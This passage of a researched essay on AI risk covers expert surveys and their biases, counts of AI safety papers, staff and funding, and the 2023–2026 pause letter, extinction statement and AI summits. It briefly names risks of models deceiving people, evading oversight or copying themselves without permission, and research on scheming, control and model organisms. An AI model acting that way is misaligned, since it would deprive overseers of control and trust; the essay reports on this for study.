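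The AI Impacts respondents had similar priorities when Grace and colleagues asked them how much concern 11 possible scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information came top, with 86% choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern, followed by the manipulation of public opinion with 79%. A powerful AI system causing a catastrophe because its goals were set wrongly came seventh in the ranking by extreme concern. The general mood was also similar in both surveys. In the UCL survey, 87% thought that the benefits of AI outweigh or balance the risks.

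O'Donovan and colleagues describe another survey, of 2,352 scientists who work on AI. The largest group, 41%, saw both high risks and high benefits, which may explain how the same people can give both sets of answers.

On the usual way of weighing risks, a 5% chance of extinction is far worse than a near certainty of more misinformation, because 5% of eight billion people is 400 million expected deaths. A researcher who had done this calculation and believed it would surely name extinction as her main worry. Perhaps people worry most about what is close and visible, regardless of the numbers, as Sam Harris said of himself. Or perhaps researchers give the 5% figure when asked and never think about it again. In either case, the UCL question is probably the better guide to what is on researchers' minds, and the AI Impacts questions to what they would admit is possible.

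### People who did not answer

Most people invited to either survey did not take part. The response rate was about 15% for the 2023 AI Impacts survey. O'Donovan and colleagues reported a rate of 7.6%, which corresponds to the 7,595 people who started their questionnaire. Only 5,318 finished it, and the 3,718 who described their main worry were under 4% of those invited.

A larger survey doesn't correct for non-response. With thousands of answers, random error is about two percentage points on the 38% and half a point on the 3%, but those margins apply only to people like the ones who replied. If a share *r* of the people contacted respond, and a share *p* of respondents hold some view, the share of everyone contacted who holds it can be anywhere from *rp*, if no non-respondent holds it, to *rp* + (1 − *r*), if they all do.

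For the AI Impacts figure, *r* is 0.15 and *p* is 0.38, so *rp* is 5.7%. Strictly speaking, the true share who give an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance could be anywhere from 5.7% to 90.7%. For the UCL figure, *r* is 0.076 and *p* is 0.03, so the share whose main worry is existential risk could be anywhere from 0.2% to 92.6%.

The extremes are implausible, so a milder assumption is more informative. If people who didn't answer the AI Impacts survey were half as likely as respondents to give at least a 10% chance of disaster, the share for everyone contacted would be 0.15 × 38% + 0.85 × 19%, or about 22%. If people who didn't answer the UCL survey were twice as likely as respondents to name existential risk as their main worry, the share would be 0.076 × 3% + 0.924 × 6%, or about 6%. Even with that much bias, a sizeable minority of AI researchers would see a real chance of disaster,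 but few would name it as their main worry.

To reduce bias, Grace and colleagues paid participants and revealed little about the subject before people agreed to take part. They found that most groups had responded at similar rates, and that only about 10% of respondents had thought extensively about the social effects of smarter-than-human AI. These findings make it unlikely that activists made up much of the sample. They are weaker evidence about the people who did not respond, whose views are unknown.

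*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a study of the audience at a Harvard talk, shows how much self-selection can matter. Before the talk, the audience answered the first AI Impacts question about extinction. On average they put the probability at 50.5%, compared with 16.2% for the AI researchers. The wording and answer format differed slightly and the surveys were more than two years apart, but people who attend an evening event about AI risk are plainly not a random sample of any population.

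### Disputes about the questions

Thomas Dietterich, the former AAAI president who had called loss of control unlikely but worth studying, objected to the survey's questions. He argued in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that asking researchers for the probability of extinction promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat. Another researcher took part in the survey and later regretted it.

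O'Donovan and colleagues object that such questions treat AI researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and that asking for a probability hides how uncertain and divided the researchers are. They also point out that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk. Its funders have similar interests. Open Philanthropy, which had supported the first grants for AI safety in 2015, helped pay for the survey.

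The surveys contain good evidence that wording matters. Some respondents gave the year in which high-level machine intelligence would have a 50% chance of existing, and their answers put that date 17 years away. Others gave the probability that it would exist by certain years, and their answers put the 50% date 34 years away. Grace and colleagues also asked when machines could take over every occupation, which sounds much like asking when they could do every task better and more cheaply. The 50% date was 2116 for occupations and 2047 for tasks.

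Grace and colleagues cite a study of college graduates whose estimates of existential risk from AI were lower by a factor of nearly a million when the researchers gave examples of very unlikely events and their odds. A change that large would turn 5% into about one in 20 million. AI researchers are used to working with numbers, so their estimates may change less, but many of them may have written 5% only because people tend to choose a figure like that for something unlikely.

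Grace and colleagues admit that this could have affected their respondents. They reply that the people who had thought most about AI risk, and so had the most practice with small probabilities, gave higher figures. This is weak evidence, because people who are already afraid of something tend to think about it more.

In AI Impacts' *FAQ* of October 2025, Grace responded to another complaint, that only a handful of people had answered the questions about extinction. She said that 97% of respondents had answered the question on long-run outcomes, and 95% had answered one of the three more direct questions. The article's counts for those three questions, 1,321, 661 and 655, add up to 2,637 of 2,778 respondents, which matches her 95%. Because respondents were assigned a version at random, each group is an unbiased sample of all the respondents.

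This answers the complaint about numbers but not Dietterich's, because nearly everybody saw the word "extinction" before answering. A better reply to him is that the researchers were asked in several ways. One version mentioned extinction only as an example of the worst of five outcomes, and 38% still gave that outcome at least a 10% chance. The UCL question is the best available check on how many people bring up extinction when nobody suggests it, and about 3% did. A prompt can remind people of something they already believe or give them a new idea, and surveys of this kind can't show which happened.

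### Other experts and other questions

Smaller surveys also had mixed results. Grace and colleagues cite a 2019 survey of machine-learning authors in which the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 2%, lower than in any of their own surveys. In another team's 2022 survey of computational linguistics researchers, 36% of the 327 respondents agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

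Skill at forecasting may matter as much as knowledge of AI. In a third study from 2022, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good record of predicting events) gave 0.38%. Forecasters can think extinction less likely than experts do and still expect faster progress. In spring 2026, another panel predicted when an AI model would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median superforecaster said 2028 and the median expert said 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

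O'Donovan and colleagues describe a survey of 475 AAAI members in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches, the route companies were taking, was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Members who doubted scaling might still worry about AGI built some other way. In the same survey, 77% preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing AGI directly. Tech Brew (2025) reported that 51% of respondents to what appears to be the UCL survey said AI research would inevitably lead to AGI, while 24% disagreed.

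Field's survey of 111 experts suggests that AI researchers also disagree because many of them don't know the arguments. According to his abstract, 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the name for Omohundro's point that very different goals lead to the same sub-goals. The respondents who knew least about such ideas were the least concerned.

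Field thinks better explanations of the basic concepts would help. He may be right, but the link could run the other way, because people who find a danger silly have little reason to learn its vocabulary. Nor does the link show that the danger is real, since people who know the technical terms of astrology are probably also more likely to believe in it. Testing Field's explanation would require giving the arguments to randomly chosen researchers and seeing whether their opinions changed. Gates's interviews came close to this, but everyone interviewed heard the arguments, so there was no comparison group.

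### Slowing down

The latest surveys focus more on what to do than on what might happen. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on 7 November 2026 that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems. If those researchers are representative, this is a remarkable result for a profession whose 2009 panel wanted to reassure the public.

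Earlier surveys found less support for slowing down. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked respondents which pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Of the respondents, 35% chose slower progress, 27% chose the current speed and 39% chose faster progress. Tech Brew reported in 2025 that four in ten researchers opposed developing AI as quickly as possible, while 29% were in favour.

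The figures of 35%, 40% and more than half can't be read as a trend, because the questions were too different. In 2023, respondents had no option to stop, and they had to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, which removes the common objection that a rival will carry on if others slow down. Somebody can oppose developing AI "as quickly as possible" and still be happy with the present speed. And slowing frontier development might affect only a few companies, so a university researcher could support it without expecting her own work to be affected.

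The sample matters just as much. A poll of people who had already signed a petition for a pause would find a majority for slowing down in any year, and so might a poll with a very low response rate. To judge whether the November result shows a change of mind, readers would need to know whom the pollsters invited, how many replied, how the question was worded and who paid for the poll. The most convincing evidence would come from asking the 2023 question again to authors from the same six conferences and journals.

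Whether a slowdown is practical depends partly on how many organisations can build such systems, because an agreement that is already hard to reach among a handful of companies would be much harder among dozens of countries. Experts also disagree about how widely this ability will spread. In a Council on Foreign Relations survey of 350 experts, about 46% expected only a few actors to be able to develop frontier AI in 2035, while 54% expected the ability to have spread to dozens of countries and other groups.

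Some researchers seem to have accepted the most dramatic forecasts without doing much about them. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), by an academic AI researcher, describes an October 2026 event held by the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI. The academics there were wary of speculation, which the author attributes to the AI winters, when the field had a bad reputation for overpromising. The author adds that little speculation is needed now because so many of the abilities already exist. When asked about the future, some colleagues reply that AI will surely surpass people at every cognitive task soon enough, "but otherwise seem to live their lives as before".

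## 2017–2026: How much research, staff and money go to AI safety

In 2023, 70% of surveyed AI researchers wanted society to give safety research more priority, but only about 1.5% of the papers accepted that year at the three leading machine-learning conferences were on AI safety. By 2026 the share was 8.3%. The significance of that rise depends on what counts as safety research.

### What counts as a safety paper

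*AI safety* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020) is based on a search of three scholarly databases for papers published between 1985 and 2019. The researchers adjusted their search terms until about 90% of a sample of the results were on topic. Research had grown strongly since 2015, especially on interpretability, which tries to make how AI systems work understandable to people. Hardly anyone had written about AI policy before 2018. Interruptibility (whether people can stop a system) and reward hacking, which are more relevant to long-term dangers, got less attention than other topics.

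The search was so broad that decision trees, fuzzy systems and genetic algorithms each appeared as a keyword in these papers more than 700 times. A paper that explains how a decision tree grades loan applications is about interpretability, but it probably wasn't written with loss of control in mind. The 90% target also measured only how many of the results were relevant, not how many relevant papers the search had missed. Juric and colleagues warned that a good deal of interesting research appeared only in preprints and blog posts, and that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had decided not to publish most of its work for security reasons.

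Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, called the term "AI safety" "a fuzzy catch-all". They relied less on keywords and looked for groups of papers that cite one another. They started with 42 groups, read samples of the papers and kept eight groups, with 15,197 papers in total. The largest had 4,406 papers, nearly all on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a system. In one well-known case, an image classifier mistook a subtly altered photo of a school bus for an ostrich. Researchers can study this fault in existing systems without any opinion on whether AI might escape human control.

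### 2% or 8.3%?

Using a broad definition of AI safety, the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) found about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023. Output roughly quadrupled over the period, growing by 312%, according to ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*. But AI research as a whole also grew, and safety still made up only about 2% of it. In an earlier version of the study, reported by the news site Semafor, safety accounted for 5% of American AI papers and 1% of Chinese ones. The Chinese figure may be too low because ETO doesn't count articles published only in Chinese.

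A 2026 count covered 55,794 papers accepted at the three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. A language model used each paper's title and abstract to sort it into one of four classes: safety of the most capable systems, reliability and explanation, ethics and fairness, or everything else. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) applied much the same classes to 69,290 papers at ten venues, including those three.

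| Year | Safety papers at the three conferences | All papers there | Safety's share | Share at Silva's ten venues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% | – |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% | – |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% | – |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% | 6.4% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% | – |

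Between 2019 and 2026, the number of safety papers rose from 9 to 999, a 111-fold increase. The conferences accepted 4.4 times as many papers overall, even without counting NeurIPS 2026, so safety's share rose about 25-fold. Much of that increase reflects the small starting number, since four more safety papers in 2019 would have reduced it to about 17-fold. From 2022 to 2026, the share rose about eightfold, with the biggest jump between 2023 and 2024, after ChatGPT had brought language models to millions of users.

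ETO's 2% and the conferences' 8.3% are compatible. ETO's figure is a share of all AI research, and its data end in 2023, before the steepest growth. From 2019 to 2023, the three conferences accepted 22,661 papers, of which 215, or just under 1%, were on safety. This is lower than ETO's share for nearly the same years, as expected, because the conference count uses a narrower definition of safety research.

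The definition of AI safety research affects its measured growth as well as its measured size. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), counts papers on "responsible AI" at leading conferences. Their number rose by 29%, from 992 in 2023 to 1,278 in 2024. Over the same period, safety papers at the three conferences more than tripled.

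### What an automatic classifier gets wrong

"Alignment" can mean lining up two images, and "bias" can be a purely statistical term. A language model handles such words better than a keyword search, but the count still depends on how much safety content a paper needs to qualify. Silva had a second model repeat part of the work. The two models agreed for 85% of papers on whether safety or ethics was central enough for the paper to count. Most papers passed this test, so much of that agreement could be due to chance. Their agreement was 0.46 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

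The two conference counts are not fully independent. Both used models from the DeepSeek family and nearly identical classes, so they probably share many of the same mistakes. A better test is to compare Silva's labels with those in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025), which used long keyword lists, a different model and a broader definition of safety. Of the 1,882 papers that *Mind the Gap!* labelled as safety and Silva also classified, Silva's model put 27% under safety, 31% under reliability and 32% under general machine learning. On ethics papers, the two sets of labels agreed 81% of the time.

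When a subject is rare, even a low error rate can badly distort a count. For example, if 200 of 10,000 papers were about safety, a classifier might find 180 of them but also wrongly flag 1% of the others, or 98 papers. More than a third of the papers it counted would then be mistakes.

The growth at the conferences is too large for false alarms to explain. The classifier flagged 9 of 2,701 papers in 2019, so its false alarm rate that year was at most 0.33%. At the same rate, at most about 40 of the 999 papers flagged in 2026 would be mistakes. The rate may well have risen, since far more papers now study language models and use safety terms in passing, but it would have to be many times higher to account for most of the increase.

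### What the papers are about

| Subject | Three conferences, 2019–2026 | Silva's ten venues, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 (28%) | 761 (35%) |
| Alignment training | 457 (20%) | 398 (18%) |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 (13%) | 127 (6%) |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) | 286 (12%) | 422 (19%) |
| Safeguards | 199 (9%) | 124 (6%) |
| Scalable oversight | 164 (7%) | 113 (5%) |
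| Tests for dangerous abilities | 55 (2%) | 11 (0.5%) |
| Scheming and deception | 34 (1.5%) | 14 (0.6%) |
| Control (limiting the damage a misaligned model can do) | 9 (0.4%) | 2 (0.1%) |
| Biological risk | 3 (0.1%) | 1 (under 0.1%) |
| All safety papers, including subjects not listed | 2,328 | 2,182 |

The classifiers separated robustness from red-teaming differently, but together the two subjects make up a quarter of the papers in both columns. The last four subjects, which are the most closely related to catastrophe, together make up 4.3% of safety papers at the three conferences and 1.3% at Silva's venues.

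Silva concludes that the catastrophic risks the field uses to make its public case are almost absent from its published research. Silva's main complaint, however, is that safety research ignores harm to Black people, and only 11% of the safety papers mention harm to people or social groups at all. The conclusion about catastrophe is somewhat too strong, because interpretability can be work on loss of control even if an abstract never mentions it. A reliable way to read what a model has inferred would solve the problem of the diamond in the vault. But interpretability need not be work on loss of control, since Silva counts any general insight into how models represent things or reason as safety research, even in toy models. Without interpretability and the closely related work on monitoring, safety's share at the ten venues in 2025 would have been about 4.3% instead of 6.4%.

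Most of the growth has been in work that measures its results with a score. About 94% of Silva's safety papers rely on automated metrics. Agent foundations, the theoretical study of how an idealised agent would reason and act, fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025. The number of agent foundations papers rose only from six to about eight, while the total number of safety papers rose 38-fold. Hamming would have expected this, because researchers moved to the problems they had a way to attack. Some researchers consider the shift an improvement. *Safetywashing* (2024) calls alignment theory a counterproductive guide for research and argues that measurement should replace it.

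Researchers can run experiments on control and deception but publish very few conference papers on them, so a lack of methods can't be the only reason. These subjects are newer, and much safety research appears only in preprints, workshops, reports and blog posts, which both counts leave out.

### Who writes them

Five of the nine safety papers from 2019 either had an author from a dedicated safety organisation or programme or a big AI company, or acknowledged a funder of such work. The same was true of 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 whose full text was available. The number of papers without such a tie rose from 4 to 804. The search missed some ties, perhaps a tenth of the affiliations, but even if it missed half of the ties in 2026, more than two-thirds of that year's papers would still have none.

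So the growth came mainly from ordinary machine-learning researchers, and a small circle of worried people and their funders can't have produced it alone. This is the strongest evidence in any of these counts that mainstream researchers have taken up AI safety, but it is weaker evidence that they are worried about AI. Once companies were selling chatbots, preventing them from giving dangerous or offensive answers became a practical problem with benchmarks, customers and a place to publish, and a doctoral student can work on it for years without forming a view on human extinction.

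Most of these researchers also don't stay long. Roytburg and Miller found that 20,690 people wrote safety and ethics papers for twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and 78% of them wrote only one. Some are students who will write a second, but a count of papers clearly includes work by many people who were in the field only briefly.

### What AI companies publish

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) found 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 on preventing large-scale misuse or accidents. Of these, 31 were on better ways to use human feedback and 19 were on interpretability. None was on control, and one was on model organisms, which are models that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study the result.

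Estimates of how much company research goes to safety depend heavily on what the companies choose to publish. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) used a language model to sort 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic blog posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers by title alone. It found that safety's share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell clearly at Anthropic, which has the strongest reputation for safety. But readers soon pointed out that many of Anthropic's safety posts appear only on a separate alignment blog, which the analysis had left out. The three companies' figures are also hard to compare because a blog post on a company's front page differs from an entry in an index of papers.

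A commenter on *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* objected that companies rarely publish research that makes their best models more capable. If a company does 100 projects, 10 of them on safety, and publishes 8 of the safety projects and 12 of the others, safety will seem to be 40% of its work when it is 10%. Publication counts can also understate safety's share, because Google DeepMind publishes a lot of science unrelated to its chatbots.

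*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) used a broader category, "safety and reliability", which included 255 of 1,272 generative AI papers from companies (20%) and 438 of 3,140 from universities (14%) between January 2020 and March 2025. The companies' share may be higher because they are more interested in safety or because they keep more of their other research secret.

### Relabelled research and research that sells products

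The share of safety papers could have risen because researchers relabelled existing work. If they had renamed ethics papers, the share of ethics papers should have fallen as safety grew, but in Silva's data it stayed between 5% and 7% of all papers at the ten venues. Relabelled papers from general machine learning are harder to rule out. A researcher who trained a chatbot to follow instructions in 2019 would have called it dialogue research, and today the same work might count as alignment training.

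Safety benchmark results can also mislead. *Safetywashing* compared models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general ability and the computing power used to train them. About half of the benchmarks largely tracked general ability, so a company could report progress on safety just by building a bigger model. The problem was worst for benchmarks of alignment, scalable oversight and truthfulness, and smaller for those of bias and knowing when an answer is uncertain. More capable models did significantly worse on measures of flattery and of help with weapons.

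Much safety research also makes products better, as learning from human preferences did. Delaney and colleagues write that no clear boundary separates safety research from capabilities research. They argue that even a company that cares only about profit has reasons to do safety work, because it can help with reputation, regulation and making products more useful. They expected these incentives to lead to little research on model organisms, safety among many interacting AI systems, and systems that are safe by design.

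Research on those neglected subjects may be a better sign of seriousness than the total. A company may make its chatbot more polite only to attract customers, but if it pays for research with no commercial use, it probably takes the danger seriously. This comparison is about companies' motives rather than how much the research helps, since work done to attract customers may still make a chatbot safer.

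### Full-time staff

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) is the best recent attempt to count full-time-equivalent AI safety staff. It estimates that technical staff grew from about 300 in 2022 to about 600 in 2025, and that non-technical staff, in areas such as policy, grew from about 100 to about 500.

The total of 1,100 is probably too low. Readers of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* named some missing organisations, which had not come up in the search for the study. According to *Safety Research & Resources*, the figure covers organisations that explicitly present themselves as working on AI safety. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours estimates that several thousand people work on major AI risks when university and company researchers are included.

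The University College London team emailed 99,516 authors for its survey. The 600 technical staff would equal 0.6% of that number, and 3,000 people would equal 3%. Both percentages are smaller than the 8.3% share of conference papers, as one would expect if many authors write one safety paper and then work on other topics.

### Money

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest funder. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It is on track for more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. One $160 million grant, for a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, is more than 20 times the size of the whole 2015 grant programme.

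Coefficient Giving cites two main reasons for the urgency. Transformative AI may arrive within a few years, and organisations need time to grow before an expected wave of new donors. It also reports finding many more projects worth funding, but does not suggest that a solution is close. The lack of a solution did not make this funder hold back, and its main constraint now is its staff's time.

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November, lists 13 funders.

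| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | – | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven others | about $32 million | about $138 million |
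| Sum | about $570 million | about $1.85 billion |

The sums are rough. Some money appears twice because funders give to one another. The $409 million listed for Coefficient Giving in 2025 is higher than the funder's own figure because it includes a fund for global catastrophic risks in general, and Macroscopic's $100 million also covers other causes, such as animal welfare. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is Manifund's estimate, and by November the foundation had not published a list of the grants that make up this sum. The total for 2026 is probably between $1 billion and $2 billion.

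The funding also depends on very few people. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna provide most of Coefficient Giving's money, and Moskovitz is paying for nearly half of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round in 2026. If the two changed their minds, more than half of the expected total would be in doubt. The growth is therefore much better evidence of how seriously a few rich donors take AI risk than of how seriously society as a whole does.

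Private investors put $285.9 billion into AI in the United States in 2025, about 2.6 times as much as the year before, according to *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026). The listed funders' $570 million is 0.2% of that. The investment total for 2026 is not yet known. If investment stayed at its 2025 level, the $1.85 billion in safety funding for 2026 would be about 0.65% of it. If investment grew 2.6-fold again, the share would be about 0.25%, only slightly more than in 2025, even though safety funding would have more than tripled.

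The small share does not prove neglect, because much of the investment pays for chips and buildings, and safety researchers need far fewer of both. The comparison also leaves out government programmes and, more importantly, AI companies' own spending on safety. If companies spent 1% of the 2025 investment on safety, that would be $2.9 billion, more than all 13 funders together expect to give in 2026.

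## 2023–2025: Open letters, summits and shifting government priorities

AI risk became a political subject within months of OpenAI releasing the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. ChatGPT reached 100 million monthly users in two months, faster than any earlier app, according to Reuters' *AI pioneer says its threat to world may be 'more urgent'* (2023). In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, a more capable model. People who warned about AI could now point to a machine that held a conversation, which ministers and voters could try on their phones. In early May, President Joe Biden met the heads of AI companies at the White House.

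### The pause letter and the 22-word statement

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not quickly agree to a public and verifiable pause. During the pause, companies and outside experts would write shared safety protocols so that any system following them would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter also proposed government measures, including new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, audits, liability for harm and public money for safety research. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute stressed that it did not want to stop all AI research or withdraw products already on sale.

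The letter's web page shows 31,810 signatures. Elon Musk, Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio signed, but few people from the leading AI companies did. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not commented on the letter when Fortune (2023) covered it, and no company went on to pause.

Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the critique of language models that the letter cited, told Reuters in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that it was unclear what counted as "more powerful than GPT4". It was also unclear when the pause could end, because there was no agreed test for whether a system was safe beyond a reasonable doubt.

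On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence of 22 words. It says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Bengio, Russell, Geoffrey Hinton and Bill Gates. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that Meta's leaders had not signed.

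The pause letter eventually collected about 90 times as many signatures as the statement had when it came out, which Kevin Roose of The New York Times reported as just over 350. But anybody could add a name to the letter online, whereas the centre confirmed each of the statement's signatories by email or in person. The statement's support was also broader in that it included the people running the companies that the letter was meant to stop.

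This breadth was deliberate. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, told Roose that it had not wanted to push "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions", because that would have diluted its message. He wanted to unite experts who agreed about the danger but not about the remedy. An executive who signed the pause letter would have been promising to stop work on the next model, while the statement didn't commit its signatories to any action. That fits the experiments on solution aversion, in which people more readily believed that a problem existed when they didn't mind the proposed remedy.

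Other differences may have mattered. The centre first showed its sentence to a few prominent experts, whose names probably attracted other signatories. Musk's foundation was a major donor to the Future of Life Institute, so people who distrusted him had a reason not to sign its letter.

*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), an essay on the website fast.ai, questioned whether the signatories acted as if they believed the sentence. It argued that executives who signed should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to governments if they thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone. The argument applies only to executives who think the danger is that close. An executive might expect it in ten years, or believe that rivals would carry on if her company stopped. Still, the essay was right that signing required very little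 of the executives, so their signatures are evidence only of their stated opinion.

The sentence made the subject more respectable. According to the newsletter post *AI 14 A Very Good Sentence*, nobody laughed this time when extinction came up at the White House. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes a July 2023 poll of 1,001 American voters in which 70% agreed with the statement as worded. Only about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed a year later.

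### Hinton and Yudkowsky

Hinton, then 75, had announced on 1 May that he was leaving Google. DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) reports that he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company, which he said had acted responsibly. He no longer believed that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. Critics had dismissed Stephen Hawking as an outsider, but they could not dismiss Hinton that way because his research had helped make the new systems possible.

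A few days later Hinton told Reuters that AI might be a more urgent threat than climate change. He said it is easy to recommend what to do about climate change, since people just have to stop burning carbon, but "for this it's not at all clear what you should do". He called a pause "utterly unrealistic" and wanted a lot of resources put into finding an answer. Andrew Ng had treated the lack of a solution in 2015 as a reason to work on something else, while Hinton saw it as a reason for more effort. They disagreed about how close the danger was, which may explain their opposite conclusions.

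Eliezer Yudkowsky went much further in a six-minute TED talk that spring. According to *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he said there was "nothing resembling a real engineering plan for us surviving" that he could criticise. He did not think the problem was unsolvable in principle, but scientists usually solve hard problems by failing and trying again, and he expected the first serious failure with a system smarter than people to kill everyone. He also said that a method that worked on weaker systems might fail on the first truly dangerous one, and that six months would not be nearly enough time to prepare.

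Yudkowsky admitted that he had no realistic plan. His "best bad take" was an international ban on large training runs, enforced by tracking sales of the specialised chips and monitoring every data centre. Countries in the ban would have to be willing to risk a shooting conflict to destroy an unmonitored data centre elsewhere. Officials could have drafted the tracking rules without solving alignment, so governments had at least one proposal. In terms of Kingdon's model, they lacked a motive to adopt it, and Yudkowsky did not expect them to.

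### Bletchley and Seoul

In response to the pause letter, a committee of European lawmakers asked Biden and the president of the European Commission to convene a global summit on AI. Britain hosted the first summit, and three more followed.

| Summit | Severe risks in the main texts | Who signed |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Possible "catastrophic" harm; joint study of the risks | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China |
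| Seoul, May 2024 | Two kinds of severe risk; a plan to propose thresholds | 27 countries and the EU, without China |
| Paris, February 2025 | No thresholds; more on access, work and sustainability | Dozens of countries, including China, without the United States or Britain |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | No binding commitments; more on sharing the benefits | Dozens of countries, including the United States and China |

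In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, the signatories accept that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They name misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" as possible causes, and single out cybersecurity and biotechnology. The declaration does not mention extinction, but it was remarkable that the American and Chinese governments both signed it, fourteen years after a panel of leading AI researchers had wanted to reassure the public about loss of control.

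The signatories agreed to study the risks together and to develop policies in their own countries, but they set no limits on what companies could build. A ministerial statement to the UK Parliament listed more tangible results. Britain had launched the world's first AI Safety Institute to test models and do research, encouraged companies to publish their safety policies, and commissioned a report led by Bengio on the state of the science.

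Governments had put their concern in writing, and they adopted the proposals that were easy and ready. The pause letter had called for more demanding measures, including regulators, audits and liability, but most governments at Bletchley left these for later. The lack of a technical solution can't fully explain the delay, because none of these measures required a way to align a superintelligence.

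At Seoul, ministers were more specific about the risks they feared. Their statement, reproduced in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), describes two ways a model could pose severe risks. It could give meaningful help to people trying to make or use chemical or biological weapons, or it could evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. National leaders had signed a separate declaration the day before, which covers safety, innovation and inclusion but does not mention severe or catastrophic risks.

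The ministers also planned to define thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without further safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks explaining how they would measure the risks of their most capable models. China took part in the talks but is not listed as a signatory.

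A threshold for severe risk is hard to set. Suppose that 20% of biology students complete a difficult laboratory task without help, and 30% do so with the help of a model. To decide whether the extra ten points make the risk severe, a regulator needs to know how many people would try to make a weapon, whether they resemble the students, and whether this task is what usually stops them. If 100 people like these students tried and the task was the only obstacle, the model would add ten successful attackers. If nobody could get the raw materials, it would add none. Governments had asked for thresholds but had no method they could adopt for measuring the risk, and this gap was partly technical.

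The companies made more progress, because each could set its own thresholds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that 12 companies published or updated a safety framework in 2025. The frameworks may not be binding, since each company can also change the thresholds it set.

### How the International AI Safety Report handles disagreement

An interim version of the report commissioned at Bletchley appeared before the Seoul summit, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026. The report reviews evidence but does not recommend policies. Bengio chairs it, about 100 experts contribute, and advisers nominated by some 30 countries, the EU, the United Nations and the OECD comment on drafts. Governments do not approve the wording, as they do line by line for the summaries of the UN's climate panel. A government can therefore welcome the report without accepting any particular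 claim in it, and the writers can describe dangers that some of their sponsors would rather play down.

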